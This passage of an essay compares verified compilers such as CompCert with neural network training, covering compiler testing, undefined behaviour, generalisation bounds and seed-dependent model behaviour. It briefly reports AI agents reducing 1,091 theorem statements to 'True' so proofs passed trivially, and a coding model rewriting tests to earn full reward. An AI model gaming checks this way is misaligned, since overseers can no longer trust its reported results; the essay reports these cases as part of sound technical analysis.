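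By 2009 CompCert had taken about three person-years of work and came to 42,000 lines, roughly three quarters of them proof. AI has since made such proofs much faster to produce. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had an AI agent prove semantic preservation for one pass of another compiler, CertiCoq. The agent finished the 7,800-line proof in about 96 hours, whereas experts had spent several months on a closely related pass. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that one expert directing many agents moved CompCert's core to a different proof assistant, Lean, in about six weeks.

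But a proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. Early in that project, reviewers discovered that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which is trivial to prove, and the code had still built without errors. Wang and colleagues had arranged a review before the main proof effort because Lean will accept a valid proof even when the statement is wrong.

CompCert's proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, by its developers' count. It begins after preprocessing and ends at assembly language, so users have to trust the assembler and linker. They also have to trust that the formal semantics describe C and the processor accurately, which Leroy considered perhaps the most delicate issue.

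The correctness proofs for Axon, a compiler for a small language, were valid, but they applied to a model that differed slightly from the real machine. An AI agent wrote Axon and proved it correct in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a test that caught the compiler storing values in a register that macOS reserves. A proof could easily have missed this, because the formal model described the processor and not the operating system. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports a later test that ran 8,200 random instruction sequences through both the model and a real machine, and 82% of them exposed a defect. The defects came from five faults, all in the model of the machine or in the unproved code that prints the assembly. One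 fault made the model put negative fractional numbers in reverse order.

### Most compilers have no proof

A defender of the compiler analogy can object that CompCert is a rarity. Most C programs are compiled with GCC or Clang, and nobody has proved either correct. If people govern ordinary binaries without such a proof, it seems unfair to fault neural networks for lacking one.

The evidence for the objection is strong. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each one with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. Each version printed a checksum of the program's variables at the end, and if one checksum differed from the others, the compiler behind it probably had a bug. Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and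 202 in LLVM, the optimiser and code generator behind Clang. Every compiler they tested, including some routinely used for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in the part of CompCert that prepares the source for translation. That part had no proof at the time, and Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover more of it. The testers also found that the formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. But they found no optimiser bugs of the kind they had found in every other compiler. They tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six CPU-years (six years' work for one processor) and found no wrong-code bugs.

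One of Csmith's developers later put a million random programs through CompCert 2.0. CompCert made no mistakes, while GCC, run for comparison with its optimiser off, miscompiled one program. He then ran a million more through CompCert 2.1, with a newly added optimisation turned up high, and none of the compilers made a mistake. By then ordinary compilers had also become very reliable, at least with their optimisers off, but he expected them still to miscompile a few programs in a million with their optimisers on.

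More recent work continues to turn up miscompilations, the errors in which a compiler silently turns a valid program into code that does something else:

| Work | Compilers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* | GCC and LLVM | 66 bugs, of which 30 were miscompilations |
| *GapForge* (2026) | GCC 14.3.0 and LLVM 19.1.0 | 12 failures, of which 4 were miscompilations |
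| *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) | the compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs | 25 miscompilations, 17 of them caught before release |
| Regehr (2026) | Claude's C Compiler, written by AI | 14 of 101 Csmith programs miscompiled |

In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* (2026), an engineer who has worked on compilers for a decade describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that read compiler code. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, many of them miscompilations.

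Few of these bugs seem to affect the programs people actually write. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) counted at least 124 miscompilations, fixed by LLVM's developers between July 2024 and September 2026, that could plausibly affect Rust programs. They then compiled 13 existing programs with and without known bugs of this sort in the compiler, producing 552 pairs of binaries. In 447 pairs, the binaries were byte-for-byte identical. In the other 105, either the code was the same or the binaries agreed on every input tried.

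The objection is right about guarantees, because nearly all the software in use was built with compilers that have not been proven correct. People trust GCC because it has passed many tests and because millions of programs compiled with it work, and someone could trust a neural network for similar reasons.

But a miscompilation is an error, and people can agree that it is one. Here is a function that one version of GCC got wrong:

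```
int foo(void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

A C function tests whether 1 is greater than 255. It should return 0, which means false in C, but the version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04 produced code that returned 1. The semantics of C determine the correct answer, so nobody had to ask the programmer what the function was for or ask users which answer they preferred.

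In fact there was no programmer to ask about most of Csmith's programs. They are random tangles of loops and arithmetic that serve no purpose, and each one still has a right answer. The testers could use a vote among compilers to discover that answer, but the vote doesn't make it right. If every compiler had returned 1 for the function above, every compiler would have been wrong. (This would also have defeated Csmith, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers make the same mistake on a program.)

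GCC and LLVM developers fixed most of the bugs that Csmith found, and the GCC team classed 25 of them as release-blocking. Developers had fixed 56 of the 66 bugs that Ni and Li reported by the time the paper appeared. A mismatch between an ordinary binary and its source therefore counts as an error, even when nothing guarantees that the two match. CompCert adds a guarantee that it meets this standard, which also applies to GCC.

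### Where C sets no requirement

That standard of correctness doesn't cover every case. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which the language sets no requirement, so the compiler may produce anything. They include reading past the end of an array and adding two ordinary integers whose sum is too large to store.

Even for `return x + y;`, the C standard doesn't define the result when the sum is too large for an `int`. On most machines, the largest `int` is 2,147,483,647. If x is that number and y is 1, the two instructions that Clang produced wrap around and return −2,147,483,648. This isn't a miscompilation, because the standard allows any result in this case.

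Compilers use the gaps in a language's specification to make programs faster. Yang and colleagues give the example of `(x+1)>x`. A compiler may assume that x + 1 never overflows, which makes the comparison always true, so GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all replaced it with 1. The same compilers evaluated the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer, which would make the comparison false. The specification permits both results, even though they conflict.

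Undefined behavior can disable a program's safety checks. Google's Native Client was a system for running untrusted code safely in a web browser. During a routine cleanup of its source code, a programmer changed a safety check so that it shifted a 32-bit integer by 32 places, which is undefined. The compiler turned the check into an instruction that does nothing.

Compilers most resemble training here. A person states a requirement that covers some cases, and an automatic process then optimises for something else, which for a compiler is speed. Nobody chose what happens in the remaining cases; it is a by-product of the optimisation. That behaviour may change with a new compiler version or when someone switches on an optimisation, so a programmer who saw the safety check pass a test before the change would have learned little about what it would do afterwards.

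The resemblance is limited, because the standard identifies what is undefined. A programmer who knows that overflow is undefined can check the sizes of x and y before adding them. Csmith has to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour automatically, since compilers can disagree about a program that has any of them without any compiler being wrong. It analyses code as it generates it and wraps risky arithmetic in checks. Ni and Li ran each of their generated functions on many random inputs and kept only the inputs that triggered no undefined behaviour.

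People can also close a gap in a specification by defining what should happen there. CompCert, for instance, defines the result of integer overflow, but it classes most other undefined behaviour as "going wrong", which its correctness theorem doesn't cover. *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu, 2025) found that, in the benchmarks and categories tested, exploiting undefined behaviour made programs compiled with LLVM hardly any faster, and that small improvements elsewhere could often recover the speed lost by not exploiting it. Compilers' freedom in these cases is therefore partly a policy choice, and the people who write standards and compilers could remove much of it.

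### A wrong program, compiled correctly

Semantic preservation has a simpler limit, which applies even to programs without undefined behaviour. If a programmer mistypes `x + y` as `x - y`, CompCert will faithfully translate the subtraction. A compiler that guessed the programmer's intention and added the numbers would violate semantic preservation.

Property 4 has this limit because it begins "if S satisfies Spec", and the compiler does nothing to establish that condition. Engineers have to establish it separately, by testing the source, reviewing it or proving something about it. For the most critical software, they use proof tools on the source, and Leroy built CompCert mainly because a compiler bug could make the binary violate what they had proved. If they haven't shown that the source meets its specification, the theorem is no reason to think that the binary does.

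## What gradient descent guarantees

Training has an exact objective, and statisticians have proved several results about models that do well on it, but there is no theorem like CompCert's for training.

Suppose the training set has n examples, each an input x with a wanted output y. Write f_w for the function a network computes when its weights are w, and ℓ for the loss on one example. Training tries to make this average small:

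L(w) = (1/n) [ℓ(f_w(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f_w(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f_w(xₙ), yₙ)]

For the one-weight network y = wx, n was 2 and ℓ was the squared error. On that problem, gradient descent with a small enough step size always approaches the lowest possible loss. It generally isn't guaranteed to do so for large networks, but this matters less because developers can compute L(w) and see how low it is.

A low average training loss limits how many training examples the model can predict badly. Suppose a language model's loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token, and its average loss is 0.1. Any token given a probability below one half has a loss above 0.69. Since no loss is negative, at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of the training tokens can have a probability that low.

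The average doesn't show which tokens those are or how much they matter. If a medical model gets one answer in a million wrong, its error rate is the same whether that answer is a misspelt street name or a lethal dose. L(w) is computed only from the n training examples, so a low value alone implies nothing about any other input.

A better optimiser wouldn't change this. In *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?*, Bornholt replaced gradient descent with a solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. One of his networks learned to tell cats from aeroplanes using 40 tiny pictures. It got 95% of them right, and the solver proved that no other weights could do better. That proof is as rigorous as anything in CompCert, but it covers only the training pictures, and the network did much worse on new ones. Another network got all 100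 of its training digits right but only 15% of a test set, where guessing would get about 10%.

### Two functions that fit the same data

Suppose every training example has an x between 0 and 10, and y = x. The function y = x fits these examples perfectly. So does y = min(x, 10), which returns x up to 10 and 10 after that. More examples from the same range won't distinguish the two functions, because they agree everywhere in it. At x = 1,000, though, the first returns 1,000 and the second returns 10.

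This is underdetermination, the situation in which many different functions fit the training examples equally well. A network with two weights shows what gradient descent does about it:

y = wx − v·max(x − 10, 0)

The expression max(x − 10, 0) is zero until x passes 10 and then rises. Many real networks consist largely of expressions like it. This one is zero on every training example, so changing v has no effect on the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to v is therefore zero, and gradient descent brings w to 1 without moving v from its random starting value.

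| Starting value of v | Function after training | Training loss | Output at x = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y = x | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | y = min(x, 10) | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | rises to 10, then falls | 0 | 5 |

Two developers could run this code on the same data and get different functions because they used different random seeds (the numbers from which a program derives its random choices). Neither could tell from the data which function was better. By contrast, a C compiler given `return x;` must produce a program that returns 15 when x is 15.

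### What clean tests can prove

Besides checking the training loss, developers test the finished network on new examples. If those examples are drawn independently from the same source as the inputs the network will later receive, the results support a guarantee about its performance in use.

Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about e⁻³, or 5%, when p is 3/n, and smaller when p is larger. So if the network passes all n tests, a developer can state with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 3/n.

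For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%. This is good enough for many purposes, but a system with that error rate would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

The same arithmetic applies to compilers. CompCert 2.0 compiled a million random programs without a mistake. That result alone supports an error rate of at most about three in a million on programs of that kind. CompCert's proof rules out the remaining errors in the part of the compiler it covers.

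The 3/n rule also requires the developer to finish the network before looking at the test results. If they try 50 versions and keep one that passes, it may have passed by luck. They can allow for this by requiring less than a 5% chance that even one bad version passes, which raises the bound from 3/n to about 6.9/n. This increase is small for 50 versions, but training chooses among vastly more.

### Counting the possible networks

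A standard result in learning theory extends this idea to the training data itself. Let H be the set of all models that training could return, and |H| the number of models in it. If the n examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

"True error" means the error rate on the source the examples came from. For one model chosen in advance, the true error exceeds the training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. With |H| models, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H|·e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root.

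The proof does not depend on gradient descent. The bound would also hold for weights that Bornholt's solver found or that someone picked arbitrarily.

A small network with 1,000 sixteen-bit weights has 2^16,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11,090. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.074. A network that gets 2% of its training examples wrong therefore has a true error of at most about 9.4%. For a network with a billion weights, the same calculation adds about 7,400 percentage points to the training error. Researchers call this bound vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 100% anyway.

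More data tightens the bound. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. If those tokens were independent draws, the formula at sixteen bits per weight would add about 38 percentage points to the model's error rate at guessing the next token. That bound would be weak but not vacuous. The formula doesn't apply, though, because each token in a document depends on the ones before it.

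### Bounds for language models

Researchers have got around both problems, the number of weights and the dependence between words. They handle the number of weights by compressing the model. In the formula, ln|H| is proportional to the number of bits needed to pick one model out of the class. If a model with a billion weights fits into a small file, researchers can use the file's size instead of the full count, provided they fix the compression method before seeing the data.

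*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) contains the first bounds of this kind to beat random guessing for language models. The bounds treat whole documents as the independent examples. Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, good bounds required compressing the models so much that they generated ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used a theorem that allows each token to depend on earlier ones. This gave them trillions of data points instead of millions and let them use ordinary compression. For Meta's LLaMA2-7B, with its weights compressed to two bits each, they proved that the model's first guess at the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bound for the 70-billion-weight version was looser,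 at 58.3%, because the larger file outweighed the better predictions. The bounds were also looser for the chat versions, which most people would talk to.

For these figures, "new data" means that each token is drawn again while the text before it stays as it is in the dataset. The bound doesn't cover different contexts, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the bound is still informative, since many words could follow most passages, and a closely related measure tracked the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks.

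Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the mathematics in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* and worked through a typical case. The model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a training loss (−ln p) of about 2, compared with about 11 for random guessing. Their bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is about 1.8, so the expected loss is at most about 3.8. On its training data, the model assigns the right token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average. The bound guarantees about 2%, compared with 0.002% for guessing.

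The newest bounds rely on a more efficient way to describe a model. In *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), a "student" model generates candidate texts for its own training, and a "teacher" model, which learns from real data, picks the text the student trains on. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the same random numbers can regenerate the candidates, so a list of the teacher's picks is enough to rebuild the student. The list is short because each pick takes very few bits to record when the two models already make similar predictions.

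For language models trained with the usual balance of size and data, the list came to about one bit per weight, and the figure fell as the models grew. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from four-bit compression, even assuming that such compression loses no accuracy. If the trend continues, the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss will shrink towards zero. However, the guarantee applies only to the student, not its teacher, so getting a bound for an existing model would require training a student to imitate it.

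This is impressive progress on a problem that looked hopeless when researchers only counted weights. But even a perfect bound of this type would cover only average performance on data from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes testing on held-out data as giving a "contract" about a model's overall performance on future data from the same distribution. The functions y = x and y = min(x, 10) both satisfy that contract perfectly for inputs from 0 to 10, and no theorem about that range can favour one over the other.

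The bounds also cover only the loss that researchers choose to measure. Finzi and colleagues say that bounding the quality of the text a model writes might be more relevant than bounding its loss on existing text. CompCert's theorem, by contrast, doesn't need a new version for each requirement.

### Same data, different behaviour

What happens in the example with v also happens in practice, where training sets are huge and varied. The best-known evidence comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer.

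On new examples from the usual source, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs designed to detect a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The shortcut usually works on ordinary examples, but it fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", because the first doesn't imply the second. On pairs like this, the worst copy got 0% right and the best got 66.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

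Ordinary test scores would have given someone almost no basis for choosing among the 100 copies. According to the later paper *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies fall into two groups, one that uses grammar and one that treats a sentence more or less as a bag of words. The two groups also occupy separate regions of low loss.

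D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in image recognition, medicine and other fields. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had already learned from a much bigger collection of images. They then tested both on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, the dataset they had trained on, and on altered ones. The figures are average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

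| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The 50 copies differed far more in accuracy on some altered images than on ordinary photographs, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones. The models weren't trained on altered images such as pixelated photographs, so a drop in accuracy is unsurprising. But if the change in images were the whole explanation, accuracy should have dropped about equally for all the copies. The larger model was much more accurate throughout. Its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

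The medical case is more worrying because the change was so ordinary. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on this camera than on the standard test. Two copies whose confidence levels were nearly identical for every familiar camera differed clearly on the new one.

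### The clock and the pizza

A related claim is that networks trained on the same data can learn different algorithms. The standard example is modular addition, which works like addition on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 plus 3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a "clock" with 59 hours and reported two main methods. In the Clock method, the network places both numbers on a circle and adds their angles. In the Pizza method, it finds the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint lies in. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned.

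Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They re-examined both kinds of network, including trained ones that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that the supposed Clock network arranges its numbers in the same disc-like pattern as the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds a single method in both. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth number, and the groups together pick out the right one.

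So modular addition is now better evidence that separately trained networks learn the same algorithm than that they learn different ones. Even if the algorithms had differed, that wouldn't have been a failure by a compiler's standards, just as it isn't a failure when Clang chooses `lea` over `add`. With 59 hours there are only 3,481 possible questions, and if two networks answer all of them correctly, how they do it makes no difference to a user. The BERT copies are a problem because they give different answers.

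### Larger and newer models

BERT and ResNet-50 are old and small by current standards, but for some abilities the variation across random seeds persists. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that performance on certain tasks, including grammar and handling inputs longer than those in training, splits into two clusters across seeds, so that a model either learns a task or doesn't. They argue that some of the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger models come from a gradual rise in the probability of landing in the better cluster. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this to the course of training, using ten seeds for each of five sizes of language model. The abilities appear abruptly, when a model learns the particular attention patterns that a task needs.

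These models have at most 410 million weights, and there are signs that larger models end up more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained identically except for their random seeds. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words like "the" than on rare words and content words. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four small models with different seeds also developed much the same large-scale internal organisation.

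*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) gives figures for a model with 14 billion weights, trained three times on the same worked mathematics problems:

| Benchmark | Average score | Standard deviation across three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 93.4 | 0.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.2 | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 51.7 | 0.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.7 | 1.6 |

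The scores hardly move, even in subjects the training examples didn't cover. This is evidence against the idea that how a large model turns out is mostly a matter of chance, but it is weaker than it looks. All three runs began with the same pretrained weights, and three is few compared with McCoy and colleagues' 100. More importantly, these scores are broad averages, and a broad average failed to distinguish the BERT copies.

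The training method also seems to matter. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares three models and five sequences of further training, each with three seeds. The models' agreement with a set of values typically varied between seeds by 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, generally made the outcome less sensitive to the seed. Such comparisons are still rare for large models because repeating the training is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes.

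### The preference for simple functions

Someone who trusts training can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that gradient descent doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit the data. Large networks usually work well on new inputs. They would hardly ever do so if the choice were random, because far more useless functions than useful ones fit any training set. Something other than fit must therefore be guiding the choice, and simplicity is a plausible candidate.

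In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on real labels, and it did well on new images. They then shuffled the labels at random and trained the same kind of network again, and it memorised the shuffled labels almost perfectly. The first network could evidently have memorised the real labels too, with an equally good training loss, but it learned something that carried over to new images.

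In 2022, Power and colleagues trained a small network on part of a modular addition table. It soon got all the training sums right but did no better than chance on the rest. They kept training, though the training loss was already near zero, and much later its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. The network had replaced thousands of stored answers with a short method, though both solutions fit the training sums.

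On this view, training is a practical way of searching for short programs that explain the data. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal version of this search, though no computer could carry it out. If the world follows fairly simple rules, the simplest explanation of the examples will often be right about other cases too. The compression results fit this view. Qiu and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss, those with more weights had shorter descriptions.

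Developers commonly add a small penalty for large weights, called weight decay. In the two-weight network, this penalty shrinks v to zero whatever its starting value, because nothing in the data affects v. All the random seeds then lead to the same function, which is very close to y = x, the function most people would have guessed.

This probably explains a good deal of deep learning's success, but even its supporters present it as a hypothesis. They can't yet say precisely what counts as a program inside a set of continuous weights, or why the small steps of gradient descent should find a short one.

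The simplest function that fits the examples may be the wrong one. Suppose the examples from 0 to 10 describe a pump, where x is the flow an operator requests and y is the flow the pump should deliver. If the pipe bursts above 10, the right function is min(x, 10), but weight decay reliably leads to y = x. Similarly, many of the copies of BERT learned to check whether the words overlap, which is simpler than working out who visited whom. That rule worked well on ordinary examples.

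### Whether a tendency is enough

People routinely rely on tendencies without proof, as GCC's users do. If training nearly always produces a function that behaves sensibly, demanding a proof seems pedantic.

For many uses, a measured error rate is almost as useful as a guarantee. A network that sorts holiday photographs can have an error rate of 0.03%, or even 3%, without anyone minding, because users will mostly give it the kind of pictures its developers tested and can see when it makes a mistake.

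An error rate of 0.03% is an average, though, and the failures may not be spread evenly. They could all occur with one type of camera, and every copy of the network would then fail on it in the same way. An attacker can also search for the inputs that fail and use only those, which makes the average irrelevant. A proof that covers every input remains valid in both cases.

GCC's reliability also differs from a network's outside the tested range. A strange new program may trigger a bug that no test has found, but the semantics of C still determine what the program should have done, unless its behaviour is undefined. If the pump's developers collect an example at x = 15, however, they have to decide whether y should be 15 or 10 before they can add it to the training set.

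## Whether there is a specification for training to translate

The pump's developers have to choose between 15 and 10 because nothing they have written so far specifies which to use. A defender of the compiler analogy could answer that there must be a requirement somewhere, since people who train a network want something from it. Whether wanting something amounts to having a specification depends on what a specification is.

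A sheet of paper with the line "Bus 7, 8:14" could be a timetable or an observer's log. If the bus comes at 8:20, the bus is late according to the timetable, but the log is wrong. The words are the same in both cases. The difference is whether people correct the bus or the paper when the two don't match.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* draws the same distinction for software, following the work of Raymond Turner. A description reports what a system is like, so people revise it when it doesn't match the system, whereas a specification prescribes what the system must do, so people revise the system instead. Turner calls this the specification's "correctness jurisdiction" over the artefact. He admits that this is an idealisation, because people do revise specifications, for instance when one would cost too much to meet or doesn't express what the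 customer wanted.

Ordinary software has several layers of this kind. The encyclopedia's example is a phone app that filters out call centres. The top layer is an intention, the customers' wish to be rid of the calls. The next is a specification, which requires the app to keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every few days and block any call from a number on it. The remaining layers, in descending order, are the algorithm, the source program, the machine code and the running phone. Each layer sets the standard of correctness for the ones below it. The source program is wrong if it lets a blacklisted number through, and the binary is wrong if it departs from the source program. A compiler handles only the step from source program to machine code, and the source program is a finished text with a definite meaning.

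Nobody can work out the standard from the bottom layer alone. If the app starts blocking the owner's friends, it has malfunctioned, but someone who defined its function as whatever it physically does would have to say it had gained a new function. Likewise, if a network's specification were its behaviour, no network could go wrong.

So for training to be a translation, something has to stand above the weights as the C program stands above the binary. Its meaning has to exist before training, and that meaning has to settle whether an output is an error on an input nobody has tried. There are four plausible candidates:

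| Candidate | Meaning fixed before training? | Settles errors on new inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Yes for labelled examples, doubtful for collected text | No |
| Loss or reward | Yes | Only where something can score the new output |
| Training script | Yes | Every output counts as right |
| Developers' intentions | Partly | Often, but there is no text to translate |

### The dataset

A labelled example looks like a small specification. "Input 2 should give output 4" has a clear meaning before training starts, and a network that returns 5 for input 2 violates it. In *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook for software engineers, Kästner (2025) allows that such input-output pairs could count as partial or implicit specifications.

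Training examples are a very partial specification. In C's terms, the network's behaviour is undefined for every input outside the training set. A careful C programmer can avoid undefined behaviour, but almost all the inputs users send to a network are new.

People can read training examples as standing for a rule, as "2, 4, 6" stands for the even numbers, but they supply the rule themselves. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) mentions attempts to build Covid-19 detectors that produced classifiers for telling adults from children. This can happen if most of the scans with Covid come from adults and most of those without it come from children. The labels then fit both rules about equally well, so they can't show that the age classifier is a failure, though anyone can see that it is.

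Developers also correct their datasets. If a network answers "cat" for a photograph labeled "dog", and a developer looks at the photograph and sees a cat, the developer corrects the label and counts the network's answer as right. In this case the dataset was a description of some photographs, and it was wrong about one of them. Developers would not count it as correct behavior if a compiler silently fixed a typo in a program.

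The text that language models learn from is even less like a specification, since hardly anyone wrote it to instruct a network. Web pages contradict one another, and a misspelling on one doesn't mean the model should misspell. Developers therefore have to decide what belongs in a dataset, and *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes specifying data requirements as a continuing challenge. Source programs also have to meet requirements, so this alone doesn't disqualify datasets as specifications, but a source program has a definite meaning even when it fails to meet them.

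### The loss or the reward

The formula for a loss is as precise as C code, but computing the squared error on a new input also requires a target output. If the pump network returns 15 for x = 15, the squared error is 0 for a target of 15 and 25 for a target of 10.

Statisticians can avoid this problem by averaging the loss over the whole distribution that the training examples come from, instead of over the examples. The function with the lowest average loss is then the right answer, and it doesn't depend on which examples were sampled. For squared error, this function returns the average target output for each input.

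This is the most serious proposal for a specification within machine learning, but it has two gaps. It doesn't specify outputs for inputs that the source never produces, such as an x above 10, and even the best function can make mistakes. Suppose 30% of patients whose scans look a certain way have cancer. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best yes-or-no answer for those scans is "no", which misses every cancer in that group. A doctor would call each missed cancer an error, even though the best function misses it too. *Bias and Miscomputation* (Manganini, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the philosophy of machine learning, discusses this unavoidable error rate, known as the Bayes error.

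A reward doesn't always need a target. A program that checks a proof or runs tests on code can score outputs for problems nobody has posed before. Karpathy calls tasks with such a checker verifiable. The checker sets a standard in advance and applies it to new cases, so the reward comes close to being a specification. The network's output can then be judged against that standard, though it may still fail the check.

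Developers sometimes decide that a reward is wrong. If a coding model earns full marks by rewriting the tests so that they pass, its developers will change the reward. The compiler analogy fits this case quite well, because a programmer who typed `x - y` by mistake also has to correct the source. It fits less well when the reward comes from a second network that learned to predict which answers people prefer. That network's scores for unusual answers are extrapolated from examples and may be wrong, so somebody still has to decide what the right score would have been.

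### The training script

A training script is an ordinary program. The code of *microgpt*, together with its list of names and random seed, determines all 4,192 weights. (On large parallel machines, rounding can vary slightly between runs, but engineers can prevent this at some loss of speed.) If a faulty memory chip changes one of those weights, the result is wrong because it differs from what the script determines. In these respects, the script resembles the network's source code.

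But the script determines only which numbers come out. Imagine a C program that gets 1,000 random bytes from the operating system and saves them as an executable file. CompCert can compile this program, and its theorem guarantees that the compiled program will save one of the files that the source allows. The theorem doesn't cover what happens when someone runs the saved file, because that file is the program's output, not its translation.

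Training has the same structure. Compilers and interpreters turn the script into machine instructions, and processors carry these out to produce a file of weights. Faithful compilation guarantees that these are the weights the script should have produced. In principle it could guarantee more. CompCert's users can choose any condition on observable behaviour, including "writes out weights that recognise every pedestrian". If someone proved that the training script met this condition, and the compiler was correct, the compiled program would meet it too. But the proof would require a definition of "pedestrian", and even with one, nobody knows how to prove such a thing about a script.

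A good objection is that the `add` binary is also a program's output, since Clang produced it, so being an output doesn't prevent something from being a translation. But the training script then corresponds to Clang, and Clang's own code isn't the source code of `add`. Clang counts as a translator because the function it reads has its own meaning, which the binary can match or fail to match. For the script to be a translator, the data it reads would need that kind of meaning too.

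*A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It treats the training program as ordinary software with all the usual layers, but the learned model as lacking the top one, a functional specification, because what the model is supposed to do emerges only when the training program runs on the data.

The training program can contain errors. Manganini gives the example of pairing a loss meant for probabilities with a final layer whose outputs don't have to be probabilities. That loss uses the logarithm of 1 − p, so an output of 3 would require the logarithm of −2. A programmer can find this mistake by reading the code. But if the training program were the only standard, the w = 2.4 that came from a mistyped training example would be the right answer.

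### What the developers intended

The Covid network that detects age is a failure because its developers wanted it to detect Covid. Developers' intentions also determine the correct output for many new inputs, but not all, since the pump's developers may never have thought about a burst pipe.

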